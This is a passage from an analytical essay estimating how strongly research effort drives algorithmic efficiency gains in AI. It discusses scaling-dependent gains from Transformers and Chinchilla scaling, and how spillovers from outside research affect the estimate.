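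Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the ideas drive both the testing and the progress. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes effort for unrelated reasons, such as a sudden donation of computers. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a change but did not find one.

Even this qualified success is unusual. Erdil and colleagues report that often none of the available measures of effort predicts progress better than a model that ignores effort, though any of them should. For American productivity, adding the number of researchers did not improve the fit significantly (p = 0.13), and λ was negative in six of 100 resamples of the data, which would mean that research slows progress.

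The same test isn't possible for language models or vision, because the published estimates are average rates, not yearly series. The best evidence that effort matters in AI comes from comparisons within a single year. Besiroglu and colleagues found that vision teams with more compute or stronger researchers made larger improvements than other teams at the same time, which a field-wide trend can't explain. But their figures measure what one team gains from its own resources, not how much faster a field advances when every team expands, because teams may then duplicate more of each other's discoveries.

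### Gains from scaling up old discoveries

One objection to every value of r in the first table is that some of the measured growth in efficiency may come from larger training runs rather than from research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this by removing components from modern language models.

The researchers started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its components with older ones. Most of the replacements made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, saved about 15% of compute, and changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%. The savings also didn't multiply as expected. Reversing four improvements at once should have increased the compute needed by a factor of 3.4, but increased it by a factor of only 1.3.

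The switch from LSTMs to the Transformer matters far more, because its advantage grew with compute in the paper's scaling experiments. A second change, Chinchilla scaling, also matters more in larger runs. Developers had been putting too much of their growing compute budgets into larger models and too little into more training text, and in 2022 they learned to increase both equally. In the November 2025 version of the paper, all the innovations together make training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, about a third of the 22,000-fold gain in the earlier estimate that the paper was meant to explain. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for a 2,700-fold gain, or 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A later revision lowers the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1× a year, but leaves their share almost unchanged at 88%.

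How far this lowers r depends on how much credit research gets for the two discoveries. Removing all 89% leaves efficiency growth of 9% a year, which gives r = 0.07 using OpenAI's effort growth. That removes too much, because people had to invent the Transformer before anyone could scale it up.

A fairer estimate credits research with what the Transformer saved when it appeared in 2017 and subtracts only what larger training runs added later. According to the paper, a modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year as frontier training runs grow, a continuous rate of 0.49. Six years at that rate explain about a third of the 6,930-fold gain on a log scale, or 0.27 a year when averaged over 2012 to 2023. Subtracting this lowers r from 0.70 to 0.47 if efficiency grew 2.23× a year, and from 0.95 to 0.72 if it grew 3×.

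More generally, let s be the percentage by which a method's savings rise when training compute rises by 1%, and let $g_C$ be the growth rate of training compute. Measured efficiency then grows at

$$g_A = r\,g_F + s\,g_C$$

The paper takes frontier training compute to grow 4.2× a year, so the 63% implies s ≈ 0.34. The extra term would vanish as soon as training runs stopped growing, even if research continued at full speed. It is also one more quantity that can't be isolated using the historical record, because training compute has grown exponentially along with everything else.

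The correction affects some estimates more than others. The latest Transformers seem to gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM without any new discovery, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. The 2024 estimate covers the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so it includes some of this effect. Recent benchmark estimates mostly compare Transformers with each other, so they should include much less of it. Other innovations could also have scale-dependent benefits, but Ho and colleagues had too few models across a wide enough range of compute to test for this.

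The size of the correction also depends on extrapolating from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ operations to the models the paper draws conclusions about, which were trained with about 10²³. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating", and over that range a small error in the slope would produce a large error in the result. The LSTM results may also improve with better tuning, because the field took years to learn how to scale Transformers well and hardly anyone has made a similar effort for LSTMs. However, the measured slope for Transformers agrees with other published work, and Droppo and Elibol had already found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs in speech models.

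Better data is a rival explanation for the rapid gains that the experiments didn't test. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain. He concludes that existing estimates overstate the returns to research, perhaps drastically, although his higher estimate of efficiency growth raises them again. Reducing the 2024 estimate by about a quarter seems reasonable, but there is little basis for a similar reduction to growth since 2023.

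### Research outside the measured laboratories

The second major objection is that the denominator leaves out the outside research that OpenAI draws on. If that research grows more slowly than the company itself, the omission makes r too low. Ho and Whitfill think the error is probably in this direction, because companies own a growing share of large computing clusters and universities produce a shrinking share of notable models.

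Including outside research could make the estimate of r much higher. If outside research grows at 0.3 a year and has half the weight in a combined measure of effort, total effort grows at 0.73 instead of 1.15. Efficiency growth of 3× a year then implies r = 1.5. If outside research has a quarter of the weight, r is 1.2.

OpenAI learns from rival companies as well as universities, and some of these rivals started later and have grown faster. Replacing OpenAI's staff growth of 2.3× a year with 3×, the upper figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite for all leading laboratories, lowers r from 0.95 to 0.89. Faster growth in rivals' compute would lower r further, so the net effect of spillovers is less certain than it appears from the university example.

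Counting papers avoids relying on a single company. When Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of deep-learning papers on language, their central estimate of r was higher than for vision, and the whole 90% interval was above 1. But paper counts largely miss the growth of compute, so this method probably overestimates r. If academic research has substantial weight, r for language models probably lies between the paper-based estimate and the 0.95 from OpenAI's inputs, before any correction for scale.
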